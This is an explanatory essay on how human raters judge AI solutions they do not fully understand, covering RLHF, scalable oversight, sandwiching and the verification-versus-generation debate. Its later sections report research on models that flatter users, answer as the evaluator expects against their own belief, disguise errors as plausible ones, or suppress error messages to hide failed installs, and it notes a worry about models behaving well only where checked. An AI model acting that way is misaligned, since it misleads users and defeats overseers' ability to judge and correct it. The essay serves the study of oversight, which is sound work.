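# Human evaluation of solutions to problems the rater does not understand

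## What it means to judge a solution without understanding the problem

In artificial intelligence, human evaluation means asking people how good a system's output is. Developers use the answers to train models and to compare finished ones. The people who answer are called raters, whether they work for a developer, take part in a study or use a chatbot. They often have to judge a solution, such as a long program or advice about a rare disease, without fully understanding the problem. Researchers want to know how often such judgements are wrong and what kind of help makes them more reliable. To find out, they need ground truth, a right answer that the experimenter knows independently of the rater.

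A careful rater can go wrong even on a small programming problem. Suppose two functions each take a year and return whether it is a leap year. The short one checks only whether the year is divisible by 4. The long one also requires any year divisible by 100 to be divisible by 400. The long function follows the Gregorian calendar, as the U.S. Naval Observatory's *Leap Years* describes it, so 1900 and 2100 are not leap years but 2000 is. The calendar needs these exceptions because the seasons repeat about every 365.2422 days. With a leap day every fourth year, the average year would be 365.25 days long, and the calendar would drift from the seasons by more than three quarters of a day each century.

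A rater who has never heard of the rule for centuries might test both functions on 2023, 2024 and perhaps 2000. The results would match, because the functions agree on every year from 1901 to 2099. The rater would reasonably conclude that both are right and the short one is simpler, even though the short one is wrong for anyone who needs the full calendar.

More testing does not help much. The functions differ on only three years in any 400, so a rater who tried twenty years at random would see no difference about 86% of the time. A rater who tried 1900 would learn only that the functions disagree, and would need the missing rule to tell which is right. Joel Spolsky describes being in this position in *My First BillG Review* (2006), on his site Joel on Software. In 1992 he was a program manager for Microsoft's spreadsheet Excel, and a colleague had him look up how Excel numbers its days.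 February 28, 1900 was day 59 and March 1 was day 61. The extra day was evidence of an error, but Spolsky took it as confirmation that 1900 was a leap year, since 1900 is divisible by 4.

The error was older than Excel. According to Microsoft's *Excel incorrectly assumes that the year 1900 is a leap year*, the earlier spreadsheet Lotus 1-2-3 treated 1900 as a leap year because this made leap years easier to handle, and it did almost no harm. Excel copied the behaviour so that users could move their worksheets across. (Excel gets 2100 right.)

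A solution is correct if it does what the problem requires in every case the problem covers. It is simple if it has no more parts than the problem requires. Both definitions depend on the requirement, so the same code can pass under one requirement and fail under another. Analog Devices lists the leap-year compensation in its *DS1307* clock chip as valid up to 2100. If a device only has to keep time from today until then, the two functions give the same result for every year it needs. The short function is therefore correct for that device, and the exceptions in the long one are unnecessary. The full calendar requires those exceptions, so the short function is incorrect there and can't count as a simpler solution.

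Simplicity in this sense is also different from being short or easy to read. Spolsky's colleague guessed that the Lotus programmers checked only whether the last two binary digits of the year were zero, which is fast and takes little memory. This is the divisible-by-4 rule with the same parts, but few people would recognise it in this form.

Approving the short function for use on the full calendar is a false positive. The false positive rate is the share of wrong solutions that a rater accepts, and it can be very high even when overall accuracy is high. If 90 of 100 functions are right and a rater approves all 100, the rater is right 90% of the time but has a false positive rate of 100%.

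### Three things a rater may lack

"Not understanding the problem" covers several conditions that need different remedies. The simplest is a lack of subject knowledge, such as not knowing the rule about centuries. Bowman, Hyun and colleagues (2022), in *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models*, created this condition by giving people exam questions from the MMLU collection, many of which require specialised knowledge.

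Other raters have the knowledge to judge a solution but lack enough time or access to the evidence. Bowman and colleagues gave a second group questions about short stories of about 5,000 words. A fluent, college-educated reader can answer them after reading the story, which takes 15 to 30 minutes, but the participants had only five minutes. A rater who is allowed to read a program but not run it lacks evidence, because reading a program often doesn't reveal what it will do.

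A rater may also not grasp which properties of a solution matter, and this last condition is the hardest to notice in oneself. Once Spolsky had looked up the calendar rule, he declared that Excel had a bug. His colleague replied that it was not really a bug, because Excel had to import Lotus worksheets and so had to count days as Lotus did. Spolsky understood the calendar by then, but he did not know about this requirement. A reader of Ajeya Cotra's essay *The case for aligning narrowly superhuman models* (2021) compared a rater in this position to a business owner who has a lawyer draw up a contract. The owner has a rough idea of what the contract should achieve but does not know the law, and the lawyer does not know what the owner wants. The reader thought that people have had this problem for centuries and still have no good solution to it.

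A rater who lacks a fact can look it up, and one who lacks time can ask for more, but a rater who doesn't know that compatibility matters has no reason to ask about it. Another reader of Cotra's essay pointed out that an easy way to produce unqualified raters is to take people who could do the task and cut their time or withhold some of the facts. That works, but these raters keep their sense of what makes a good answer, so their success is weak evidence about people who lack that sense.

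### How judgements become training

Raters mostly give developers preference judgements, either by choosing the better of two outputs or by giving a single output a thumbs up or down. According to Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, interfaces usually offer either a five-point scale from "A is much better" to "B is much better", with a tie in the middle, or an eight-point scale, which doesn't allow ties. Developers commonly reduce the answer to "A" or "B" before training on it, which tends to remove any record of the rater's doubt.

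Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a model to produce outputs that raters are likely to prefer. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) gave the classic account of it in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, which describes OpenAI's InstructGPT models. They hired about 40 contractors, who first wrote example answers for a language model to imitate, then ranked between four and nine outputs for the same request. A ranking of nine outputs yields 36 pairwise comparisons.

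The researchers used these pairs to train a reward model, a second model that takes a request and an answer and returns a single number. Training raises the number for winners and lowers it for losers, until the gap between two scores reflects the odds that a rater would prefer one answer to the other. In the last stage, the language model writes answers, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm adjusts the language model towards higher scores, with a penalty for changing too much from its starting point. No person looks at these answers. The reward model takes the raters' place and carries over the mistakes in their judgments.

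The correct answer affects this procedure only as far as the raters know it. Lambert stresses that the winning answer is often not correct, only better than the alternatives shown, and that sometimes every alternative is wrong. Agreement among raters doesn't show that they are right. The InstructGPT contractors agreed with one another about 73% of the time, which Ouyang and colleagues considered high for such a complex task. But a hundred raters who had never heard of the rule for centuries would all misjudge the leap-year functions in the same way. Hiring more raters averages out random errors but not shared ones. *Cognitive Science*, a research agenda from the UK AI Security Institute, treats such systematic error as the central problem and lists limited attention, cognitive biases and moral blind spots among its causes.

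The contractors were also judging on behalf of other people, since customers had written most of the requests. Ouyang and colleagues acknowledged that a contractor who reads only the request may misunderstand what its writer wanted. A rater can therefore fail to understand what matters even when the subject is easy.

Lambert describes RLHF as one of three training methods that developers now combine. Another is reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, which replaces the reward model with an automatic check, for instance of the final answer to a mathematics problem. RLHF deals largely with style and with preferences that are hard to quantify. Many teams also use AI models to supply some of the preferences, and how much human judgement goes into the leading models is not public. Combining these methods still leaves human raters to judge the outputs that no program can check, which are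 often the ones they are least equipped to check themselves.

People also use preference judgements to rank models. On the public site Arena, users compare answers from two models and pick one or declare a tie. Ouyang and colleagues used their contractors' preferences as the main measure of success, and reported that the contractors preferred the largest InstructGPT model to its predecessor, GPT-3, 85% of the time. When the same raters train and evaluate a model, their ratings cannot expose their own mistakes, because an answer they wrongly prefer scores well both in training and in evaluation. Tests with known answers can expose these mistakes, and Ouyang and colleagues also ran some, including a test of truthfulness.

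### Testing oversight where someone knows the answer

Scalable oversight refers to methods meant to let people correctly supervise AI on tasks they could not judge unaided. Bowman and colleagues add that these methods should keep working after models reach roughly human level. UK AISI describes the general idea as reducing a hard judgement to easier ones that people make reliably. For example, a rater might get help from an AI assistant or listen to two models argue against each other.

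It is hard to measure whether any of this works. In the talk *Supervising AI on Hard Tasks*, Leike (2023) said that a test task should come from the real world, be too hard for people to judge directly, and have ground truth. The last two requirements are hard to satisfy together, because if people cannot judge the task, it is unclear how the experimenter would get the correct answer. *Foundational Challenges in Assuring Alignment and Safety of Large Language Models* (2024) raises the resulting practical question of what an overseer should do when a system trained by such a method seems to misbehave. The fault may lie in the system or in the overseer's understanding, and the overseer is badly placed to tell which.

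Leike's preferred solution is to plant the errors. The experimenter takes a real answer, has a person or a model introduce a subtle flaw, and randomly shows each rater either the original or the flawed version. The experimenter knows where the flaw is, so nobody needs to be able to judge the whole answer. A member of Leike's audience pointed out that raters or their AI assistants may learn to spot tampering rather than flaws, and Leike agreed that this could be hard to rule out. Planted flaws may also be easier to find than the ones models make on their own.

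The more common solution is sandwiching, which Cotra proposed in her 2021 essay. The experimenter picks a task at which a model is better than one group of people and worse than another, then looks for a way to help the weaker group reproduce the stronger group's judgements. In one of Cotra's examples, the model writes short programs, and people who cannot code try to train it as well as expert engineers could. In another, the model translates between English and French, and the raters barely know one of the languages. The experts take part only at the end, when the experimenter uses their judgements or an answer key to check how well the weaker group did. The test is invalid if the experts' knowledge reaches that group earlier.

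Finding suitable people for the weaker group is hard. Bowman and colleagues recruited five participants for each of their two tasks. In each group, one person scored so high unaided (84% and 89%) that there was little room for the model to improve their score. The researchers excluded both people from the results and acknowledged that this made it harder to notice cases in which the model doesn't help.

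A sandwiching study can provide valuable evidence that a method fails. If laypeople with an AI assistant cannot reach an answer that experts already have, there is little reason to trust the same arrangement on a question that has no experts. Success is harder to interpret. Cotra argues that if the same tools work in several fields, and for raters at several levels of ability, there is no particular reason to expect them to stop working when a model goes from slightly worse than the best humans to slightly better. This is a reasonable induction, but it assumes that nothing else changes at that point.

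Sandwiching might miss several problems. Leike worried that a model could become better than its overseers at recognising which tasks they can check, and could behave well only on those. Sandwiching would not detect this, because every task in a sandwiching study is one that somebody can check. The method also treats the experts' verdict as the truth, so an error that experts share with everyone else counts as a right answer. Fuzzy tasks, which lack clear criteria of success, are difficult to study this way because when competent experts disagree, there is no single verdict for the non-experts to reproduce. Finally, Bowman and colleagues stipulate that the non-experts "understand the task" and lack only skills or knowledge. Such studies therefore test raters who are short of facts or time, and leave out those who do not know what to look for.

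Cotra said she was unsure what to do about models that outperform every human at a task, but she made some suggestions, using stock-picking as her example. One was to give professional analysts and ordinary people the same AI assistance and see whether the models they train behave alike. If the assistance works, the raters' own expertise should no longer matter. A match would be encouraging, though the assistant could also have led both groups to the same mistake. Another suggestion was to wait a year, see which shares went up, and compare a model trained on the analysts' feedback with one trained on the outcomes. The outcomes provide ground truth that no expert had in advance. Cotra thought this use of hindsight was helpful for research but found the prospect of relying on it entirely "scary", because a sufficiently capable system might interfere with the instruments people use to measure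 outcomes.

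## Is checking an answer easier than finding one?

Raters may be able to supervise a solver more skilled than themselves, mainly because checking an answer often takes less skill than finding it. Someone who cannot complete a hard Sudoku can still confirm a finished grid by looking for repeated digits. Wei gives this example in *Asymmetry of verification and verifier’s law* and adds that a site like Instagram takes a team of engineers years to build, but anyone can quickly see whether it works. If most tasks are like this, a rater's ignorance matters much less than it seems to.

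But the larger example is less clear than the Sudoku. A visitor to the site can see that the photographs load, but not whether the company stores passwords safely. The dispute over this argument is largely about how much of what matters in a solution the rater can see.

### The class NP

Computer scientists have a precise version of the argument. One example is the problem of finding whether some of the numbers 13, 19, 26, 37, 44 and 58 add up to exactly 100. There are 63 possible selections, and someone without a better method has to work through them. Anyone who is shown 19, 37 and 44 can confirm the answer with two additions. Each new number on the list roughly doubles the number of selections, so a list of 60 has more than a billion billion, but checking any one of them takes at most 59 additions.

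A yes-or-no problem is in the class NP if every "yes" has evidence, like the selection above, that a computer can check quickly. "Quickly" means that the number of steps grows no faster than a fixed power of the problem's size, such as n² or n³, as opposed to 2ⁿ. The class P contains the problems that a computer can quickly solve from scratch. Every problem in P is also in NP, because a checker can ignore the evidence and solve the problem directly. Most computer scientists believe that some problems in NP are not in P (the conjecture P ≠ NP), which would make their answers quick to check but slow to find. Cook (2024), in *Asymmetric generation / verification costs*, gives an example from encryption. If someone multiplies two 1000-digit prime numbers and publishes the result, recovering the primes is practically impossible, but checking a proposed pair takes a split second.

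The definition covers only "yes" answers. If no selection from a long list adds up to the target, there may be no short piece of evidence for that, and a person who wants to be sure may have to rule out every selection. Similarly, it can take less evidence to show that a function is wrong than to show that it is right. The year 1900 alone shows that the short leap-year function is wrong for the full calendar, but showing that a function is right requires accounting for every year.

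### Wentworth's objection

John Wentworth, an AI alignment researcher, argued in *Verification Is Not Easier Than Generation In General* that people who conclude from P ≠ NP that checking is generally easier than solving have overlooked how NP is defined. NP is the class of problems whose answers are easy to check, so the conjecture shows at most that checking is easier than solving within that class, and it implies nothing about other problems.

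His counterexample concerns programs that halt, meaning that they eventually stop. Writing one is easy, since a program that prints a word and ends will do. But Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no procedure can correctly determine, for every program, whether it halts. If such a procedure existed, a programmer could write a program that applies the procedure to its own code and does the opposite of the prediction, running forever if the prediction is "halts" and stopping if the prediction is "runs forever". The procedure would be wrong about this program, so no such procedure can exist.

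Several commenters thought the comparison was unfair. The writer needs only one program and can choose an easy one, while the checker has to handle any program. Programs that are trivial to write are often trivial to check too. For example, a program with no loops or recursion must stop.

One commenter preferred another example with large primes. Anyone can multiply two primes, but a person who receives only the product would have to factor it to confirm that it has exactly two prime factors. If the maker also hands over the primes, the checker no longer has to factor the product. Another commenter made a similar point about halting. In complexity theory, verifying means checking a proof of the answer, and Wentworth's programmer had not supplied one. A checker who demands a proof, and sends back any that is too hard to follow, never has to attempt the impossible task of working out whether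 an arbitrary program halts.

These objections weaken the example, but they also show that supervision depends on the evidence a solver supplies. If the rater knows how to use that evidence, they can check the work with little effort. Otherwise, checking the work may be harder than solving the problem was.

### Christiano's replies

Paul Christiano, who helped develop RLHF at OpenAI, replied that most people's intuitions come from everyday delegation. He pointed out that reviewing a paper is easier than writing one, that investigators often catch fraud with a tiny fraction of the effort that went into it, and that he can recognise useful software more easily than he can write it.

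He compared the halting example to asking for a pile of sand more than six inches tall. A worker can make a twelve-inch pile, and anyone can easily confirm that it is tall enough. If the pile exceeds six inches by only a ten-millionth of an inch, the customer would need very precise instruments to check it, but can ask for a taller one instead. Similarly, a customer who asks for a program that halts might receive one that searches for a contradiction in the standard axioms of arithmetic and stops only if it finds one. The customer can say "try again" without settling whether arithmetic is consistent.

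Christiano's policy is to reject anything that is not obviously right. This rejects some good solutions, which is acceptable if the solver can easily produce more. Wentworth replied that he worried more about an adversary than about borderline cases. An adversary would look for cases "which will fool not only my verifier, but myself", and such a solution would seem obviously right. An honest mistake can seem obviously right too. The rater who tested the short leap-year function on a few recent years had no doubts about it, so Christiano's policy would not have led them to reject it.

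Wentworth also thought the everyday examples made checking look easier than it is. He argued that reviewing a paper is easier than writing one only because nobody expects reviewers to catch every problem. If missing a problem carried a death sentence, he wrote, almost nobody would feel competent to review. He made the same point about fraud, and added that secure software is easier to write than to verify.

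Christiano replied that nobody would be competent to write papers under such a penalty either. He argued that a "meaningful probability of being caught" is enough for delegation. He agreed that verifying the security of arbitrary software is much harder than writing secure software, but he thought people could still delegate the parts they can check, and that this would help them a great deal.

Both views can be true of the same reviewer. Suppose a reviewer has an 80% chance of noticing each serious fault in a program, independently of the others. If the program has ten faults, the reviewer will almost certainly notice at least one and send it back, but will find all ten only about 11% of the time. If the program has one fault, the reviewer will miss it 20% of the time. That miss rate may be acceptable for a shop's website, where the owner can repair the fault later, but not for software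 that controls a machine delivering radiation to patients.

### Finding a fault and confirming it

Christiano's other argument was that a reviewer need not search alone. Flaws are hard to find because an attacker can concentrate on hiding one, while a defender has to search everywhere. But Christiano thought that a flaw is usually easy to confirm once someone has pointed it out, so an AI system could search for flaws and a person could confirm them. He challenged Wentworth to produce software with a vulnerability that is really hard to confirm.

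According to the four colour theorem, four colours are enough to colour any map so that neighbouring regions differ. Alfred Kempe published a proof in 1879, and mathematicians generally accepted it until 1890, when Percy Heawood found a flaw, which Kempe then acknowledged. Experts had missed the flaw for eleven years but could recognise it once they knew where to look. A rater with no mathematical training, however, might have been unable to follow Heawood's objection.

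Wentworth did not think a shortage of counterexamples proved much. If there were vulnerabilities that people could not confirm, he would expect people not to notice them, and to struggle to recognise a counterexample even when shown one. He suggested looking at contests in which programmers deliberately write obscure code.

He also offered juries as indirect evidence. He argued that juries are notoriously unreliable, so there must be cases where one lawyer points out a real problem in the other's argument and an ordinary person cannot verify it. Another commenter doubted this, because courts may explain the criteria badly and jurors may choose to ignore them. The argument also requires jurors to be bad at judging what the lawyers say, but jurors who can recognise a good point may still reach the wrong verdict if neither lawyer mentions the decisive evidence.

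Christiano replied that researchers can look for faults that take an hour or a hundred hours to confirm, or that only an expert can confirm, and don't need to find one that is impossible to notice. They can also ask people to construct such faults, and work in fields where ground truth is available. For example, someone who has found a security hole but cannot convince anyone by argument can prove it exists by breaking into the system. Christiano had looked at some results from the Underhanded C Contest, whose entrants write innocent-looking programs that secretly misbehave. He thought laypeople could recognise the attacks fairly quickly once someone had pointed them out. That is useful evidence, but it is one person's impression of a small set of programs.

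One commenter saw a gap in the plan even if Christiano is right about this. Suppose an AI assistant reports faults and the programmer fixes them one by one until the assistant finds no more. The programmer can check each reported fault, but confirming those faults doesn't show that the program now does exactly what it should. The programmer still has to trust the assistant's final report that no faults remain.

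### Household goods and the incompetent delegator

In *My AI Model Delta Compared To Christiano*, Wentworth (2024) traced most of his wider disagreement with Christiano about AI to this issue. He guessed that Christiano considers checking generally easy and delegation therefore fundamentally workable. Wentworth is much more pessimistic. He predicted that if he researched a random purchase in his house, such as his keyboard, water bottle or refrigerator, he would usually find flaws he had not noticed and would gladly have paid to fix. Because buyers overlook these flaws, manufacturers have little incentive to remove them.

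He referred to an earlier argument with Christiano about single-hose portable air conditioners. These take air from the room, heat it and blow it out of the window through the hose, so warm air from outside leaks in through gaps elsewhere in the building. A buyer standing in front of one feels cold air and may never think about the leaks. Most buyers could understand the defect in a minute, but they have no reason to look for it. Spolsky was in the same position with Excel's calendar.

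Wentworth therefore regards the delegator's own incompetence as a major bottleneck. People who do not understand what they want or what to pay attention to will get work with flaws they miss, and he expects this to happen if people delegate AI safety research to AI. Christiano once proposed a model called HCH, in which a person does a little work on a problem and passes parts of it to AI systems, which divide their parts again until the pieces are tiny. Wentworth thinks this repeats the difficulties of delegation at every level. He gave Christiano's supposed position almost no chance of being right.

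Little evidence supports the household example. One commenter had the opposite experience and found that learning more about popular products mostly revealed clever features they had not appreciated. Wentworth thought his claim was testable, but that testing it would take a lot of work because someone would have to research many different products in depth.

In the same discussion, Wentworth argued that most real problems lie outside NP. For a problem to be in NP, someone must be able to write down a test for a right answer. He couldn't write a test that identifies the best refrigerator for him, because he doesn't understand his own long-term values well enough. A mathematical proof that one refrigerator was best wouldn't help, because he couldn't tell whether the proof made the right assumptions about those values.

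Another of his examples involves a product with parts from a hundred workers, any one of whom can ruin it. The company launches it once and it fails. The worker who made one connector cannot tell, even in hindsight, whether it was good.

A commenter objected that choosing a refrigerator is not a hard problem in the technical sense, because nobody has stated it precisely enough to make it a computational problem. This seems right, so complexity theory gives little support to either side. The theory describes a checker that has the correct test and applies it without mistakes, but raters who do not understand a problem often lack that test.

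### Easier is not the same as easy

Christiano did not reply to the 2024 post, and some readers thought it misrepresented him. One wrote that Christiano does not consider checking easy in general and thinks it is hard in hiring, for example. Rohin Shah, a research scientist at Google DeepMind, objected that the post attacked the wrong claim. He and Christiano hold that checking is easier than producing, which can be true even if both are hard. Hidden flaws in refrigerators count against that claim only if making a better refrigerator from scratch is easier than noticing the flaws. Another commenter observed that people can tell that a chair is comfortable or a bottle is watertight without knowing how to make either.

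Shah's distinction is sound, and his comparison is the relevant one for a person deciding whether to delegate a task or do it alone. But a rater with five minutes to judge an answer is not making that decision. If a problem takes fifty years to solve and one year to check, checking is far easier than solving, but the rater's approval after five minutes is still almost no evidence that the answer is correct.

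Another critic accused Wentworth of moving from the claim that some properties are hard to check to the much stronger claim that most important ones are. Wentworth answered that he needed only the weaker claim. If a solution fails without a certain property, and nobody can check that property, checking all the others is not enough. For example, an engineer cannot approve a bridge by verifying its cost and traffic capacity if she cannot verify whether its steel will crack.

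### How a novice chooses between experts

The philosopher Alvin Goldman considered a similar problem in *Experts: Which Ones Should You Trust?* (2001). A novice must decide which of two disagreeing experts to believe, but cannot judge the subject directly and has to rely on other signs.

A novice could listen to the experts argue. The novice may be unable to assess their premises, but might notice that one expert answers every objection while the other leaves several unanswered. Goldman thought this could provide some evidence, though a quick and confident reply may only show that an expert is good at debating.

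The novice could also count how many other experts support each side. Goldman explained why a large majority can be worthless as evidence. Suppose a follower believes whatever a leading expert believes. If the leader accepts a claim, the follower will accept it too, whether it is true or false. The follower's agreement is equally probable in both cases, so it should not change the novice's opinion. Further opinions count as evidence only if the people who hold them would have been less likely to agree had the claim been false.

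Credentials can help a novice choose between two experts if the people who award them are reliable, but the novice may be unable to judge that, and both experts may have good credentials. A novice can often spot a conflict of interest, such as payment from a company that benefits from the advice. However, both experts may have conflicts, and a bias shared by their whole profession would not help the novice choose between them.

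Goldman was most hopeful about track records. Few people can calculate when an eclipse will occur, but on the day anyone in the right place can see whether the prediction was correct. An expert with many such successes has earned some trust on questions the novice cannot check. The method fails if the expert's work never produces a result the novice can observe, or if the past successes came from easier questions. Goldman's overall conclusion about the novice's prospects was mixed.

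### Goods that buyers cannot judge

Track records are least useful for what economists call credence goods. Michael Darby and Edi Karni (1973) introduced the idea in *Free Competition and the Optimal Amount of Fraud*. Earlier work had distinguished qualities that buyers can inspect before a purchase, such as the style of a dress, from qualities they discover through use, such as the taste of tinned tuna. Darby and Karni added credence qualities, which buyers cannot judge even after normal use. One of their examples is the removal of an appendix, because a patient who recovers well may never learn whether the appendix was diseased.

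After a mechanic diagnoses a fault and replaces several parts, the owner can tell that the car runs well, but not whether a cheaper repair would have been enough. The mechanic profits from unnecessary work. Darby and Karni argued that competition does not eliminate this kind of fraud, because customers have to pay for the information that would expose it. The wish to keep regular customers does restrain it.

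A rater who has to judge simplicity is in a position like the car owner's. A running engine is good evidence that the repair worked, but it is no evidence that all of the repair was necessary. Likewise, a rater can see that a program gives the right results without knowing whether half of its code is unnecessary.

Credence qualities also help explain the argument about household goods. Wentworth's critics mentioned comfort and watertightness, which buyers discover by using a product. Wentworth was mainly concerned with defects that buyers may never connect with the product. A buyer can easily judge whether a chair is comfortable, but can find it nearly impossible to judge the long-term effects of the chemicals used to make it.

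### What the dispute turns on

Christiano's policy of rejecting doubtful work depends on how often raters feel sure of a wrong answer. A commenter on *My AI Model Delta Compared To Christiano* distinguished outputs that leave a reviewer unsure, which the reviewer can reject or query, from outputs that the reviewer confidently misjudges. The commenter expected a good reviewer to rarely make confident mistakes. That may be true of an experienced programmer reading code, but the rate has to be measured separately for raters who do not know the subject.

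How often raters catch mistakes may also depend on the solver's aims. Most people who write papers and software are trying to do good work, so Christiano's everyday examples mainly involve honest mistakes. Wentworth expects checking to be much harder when something is searching for answers that will pass. Researchers could test this by giving the same raters both ordinary mistakes and mistakes chosen because earlier raters missed them.

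Christiano's hopes for AI assistance depend on raters recognising real faults when someone points them out. Later experiments tested whether they do. Raters must also be able to dismiss false criticisms, since those who believe every criticism will reject correct solutions too.

It also matters how many serious failures become visible, and how soon. If a bad solution fails within a week, its users can correct the rater's mistake and learn which solvers to trust. Researchers could follow approved solutions for several years and count later failures, but they would miss any that nobody traced back to the solution.

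## Mathematical models of training on a rater who misses things

A mistaken rater misjudges one answer at a time, but a reward model trained on that rater's verdicts applies the mistake to every answer it scores. According to *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), developers most often build reward models on a formula that goes back to the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry, who published it in 1952 as a way to rank items from paired comparisons. If a rater perceives quality a in answer A and quality b in answer B, the probability that the rater picks A is

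P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + e^(b − a))

The probability that the rater picks A is 50% when the two answers seem equally good, 73% when A seems better by one unit, and 95% when A seems better by three. The formula describes a rater who usually picks the answer that seems better but picks the other one more often when the two seem close.

Training a reward model uses the formula in reverse, to infer scores from raters' choices. If raters pick A over B 80% of the time, the gap between the two scores is the natural logarithm of the odds, ln(80/20), or about 1.39. Enough comparisons determine every gap but not the scores themselves, because adding ten to every score would not change any prediction.

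This calculation does not separate quality from perceived quality. If raters judging leap-year functions for the full calendar choose the short one 80% of the time, it will score 1.39 higher than the correct one, and collecting more comparisons will only make the estimate more precise. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* gives the example of a rater who rewards confidence even when the answer is wrong.

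The formula also assumes that every answer has a single level of quality, which all raters perceive alike. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) describes two ways real raters break this assumption. People sometimes prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, because a different attribute decides each comparison, and no set of scores can represent such a cycle. Raters also differ in ways that pairwise choices do not reveal. If experts always choose the correct function and an equal number of novices always choose the short one, the reward model gives both functions the same score, as if every rater had been indifferent.

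### Errors that cancel and errors that don't

Suppose raters judge an answer independently, and each has a 60% chance of being right. The majority of 11 raters will be right about 75% of the time, and the majority of 101 about 98% of the time, which is the usual reason for hiring more raters. But if each rater is right less than half the time, adding raters makes the majority verdict less accurate. When each has a 40% chance of being right, the majority of 11 is right about 25% of the time, and the majority of 101 only about 2% of the time.

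The calculation also depends on the raters making their mistakes independently. Suppose they all know the answers to the same six questions out of ten and share a misconception about the other four. Each rater is still right 60% of the time, but the majority is also right only 60% of the time, no matter how many people vote. A developer who knows only the raters' average accuracy therefore cannot tell whether adding raters would help.

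Random errors do limited damage to a reward model's scores. Suppose raters would choose the better of two answers 90% of the time, but a faulty button reverses one choice in five. They now appear to choose the better answer 74% of the time. The gap between the two scores shrinks from 2.20 to 1.05, but the better answer still scores higher. A misunderstanding that raters share can do more damage, because it can give the worse answer the higher score.

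*Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) makes the same distinction for neural networks, which often learn well despite many random labelling errors but also learn errors that are all in the same direction. Such a bias may affect only one class of requests, and raters who work under the same conditions may share it. A reward model could then be reliable on most programming tasks but consistently wrong about century years, which would barely lower its average accuracy on a test.

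### What training does with the scores

Suppose raters approve 85% of correct answers, 30% of answers with visible errors, and 80% of wrong answers that look plausible. (These figures are invented.) If a model is right half the time and all its errors are visible, raters approve 57.5% of its answers. If training turns every visible error into a plausible one, approval rises to 82.5% while accuracy stays at 50%. If its errors stayed visible, the model would have to be right about 95% of the time to reach the same approval.

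Correcting a visible error raises a solution's chance of approval by 55 percentage points, while disguising it raises the chance by 50 and may be much easier. Once the errors are plausible, correcting one adds only five points, so there is little incentive to do so. By then the raters' false positive rate has risen from 30% to 80%, although the raters have not changed. A rate measured before training may therefore be a poor guide to the rate afterwards, and researchers have since looked for this change in real training runs.

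*The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) contains a theorem about an AI system that answers questions and earns a point whenever its answer matches an evaluator's verdict. If the evaluator makes mistakes that the system can learn to predict from its training, any system that reliably scores well is an "evaluation simulator", which gives the answer the evaluator would give even when it believes something else. An infallible evaluator would avoid the problem. The theorem covers only systems that have fully mastered their training score, and a system that has partly mastered it may still give its own answer to some questions.

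Training can also exaggerate a modest bias. In *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) studied this for sycophancy, which they define as agreeing with a false belief the user has expressed. They started from a standard description of the result of running RLHF to completion. The trained model's probability of giving an answer is its original probability multiplied by e^(βr), where r is the answer's reward and β is the strength of the training, then rescaled so that the probabilities add up to one.

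Suppose a model agrees with a user's mistake half the time and corrects it half the time, and that raters prefer the agreeing answer 73% of the time, a reward gap of one unit. If β is 3, the trained model agrees about 95% of the time, well above the raters' 73% preference for agreement. If the model had originally agreed only 1% of the time, the same training would raise that to about 17%, so an error that is rarer before training is also less common afterward.

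Shapira and colleagues then asked what kind of rater bias starts this process. They assumed unlimited comparisons and a reward model that fits them perfectly, to rule out limited data and poor fit as causes. They then averaged the log odds that raters prefer an agreeing answer to a correcting one, over all such pairs. If that average is above zero, even weak training makes the model more sycophantic.

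Raters can prefer agreement in most pairs without producing this result. Suppose they choose the agreeing answer 60% of the time in nine pairs, but only 1% of the time in a tenth, where the correction is very convincing. The nine mild preferences add about 3.6 to the total and the strong one subtracts about 4.6, so the average is slightly negative. In this model, one correction that nearly all raters recognise as right can outweigh many that leave them unsure.

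Raters may favour answers that agree with the user because agreement seems kinder, or because they share the user's false belief. In the second case, ignorance alone is enough to train a model to flatter. Shapira and colleagues conjectured that the bias is strongest when the person who asked the question also judges the answers, as chatbot users do, but they did not test this.

They tested publicly available reward models on questions in which the user suggests a wrong answer or challenges the model's first reply. For each question, they generated 64 answers that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the mistake. On roughly 30–40% of the questions, the agreeing answers scored higher on average. On most of the others, the corrections scored higher, and selecting the highest-scoring answers made sycophancy less common. The same mechanism can therefore strengthen accurate judgements as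 well as mistaken ones.

### A rater who sees only the log

People who have an AI agent install software usually read a log of the results, not every command. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) analyses what RLHF does when raters see only part of what happened. Earlier analyses had assumed that raters see everything, in which case enough comparisons reveal which behaviour is best.

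In this model, every possible course of events has a true value to the rater. The rater sees only an observation, such as a log, and assigns a probability to each course of events that could have produced it. The log's perceived value is the average of the true values, weighted by those probabilities. When comparing two logs, the rater follows the Bradley-Terry formula with perceived values in place of true ones. An ordinary reward model does not account for what the rater could not see, so it learns the perceived values, and training then selects the behaviour that looks best to the rater on average.

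In their main example, an agent has to install a graphics driver and then CUDA, Nvidia's software for running general calculations on graphics chips. Installing the driver earns 1 point. If the agent then tries to install CUDA, success adds 10 points and failure subtracts 5. The agent can also add a command that suppresses error messages. The rater dislikes concealment, so a hidden failure subtracts 6. After a hidden failure, the log shows only the driver installation, just as it would if the agent had stopped there.

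Suppose a rater who sees such a log thinks the agent is equally likely to have stopped or to have hidden a failure. The perceived value is then −2, halfway between 1 and −5.

| What happened | True value | Perceived value |
|---|---|---|
| CUDA installed | 11 | 11 |
| Failure shown in the log | −4 | −4 |
| Failure hidden | −5 | −2 |
| Agent stopped after the driver | 1 | −2 |

If CUDA installs successfully half the time, an agent that leaves error messages on has an average true value of 3.5 points, and the rater also estimates it at 3.5. An agent that suppresses them averages 3.0, but the rater estimates it at 4.5, so training selects the agent that suppresses errors.

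This rater is fairly skeptical and gives even odds that something has gone wrong. With these values, hiding errors looks better until the rater is more than 83% sure that a silent log conceals a failure. A visible failure always counts as −4, while silence leaves some chance that nothing bad happened.

Lang and colleagues call this deceptive inflation. The agent that training selects exhibits it if, compared with the truly best agent, it looks better to the rater and the rater overestimates it by more on average. In the example, the rater overestimates the agent that hides errors by 1.5 points and does not overestimate the open one. The definition requires only that the rater's false beliefs raise the agent's score, not that the agent intends to deceive.

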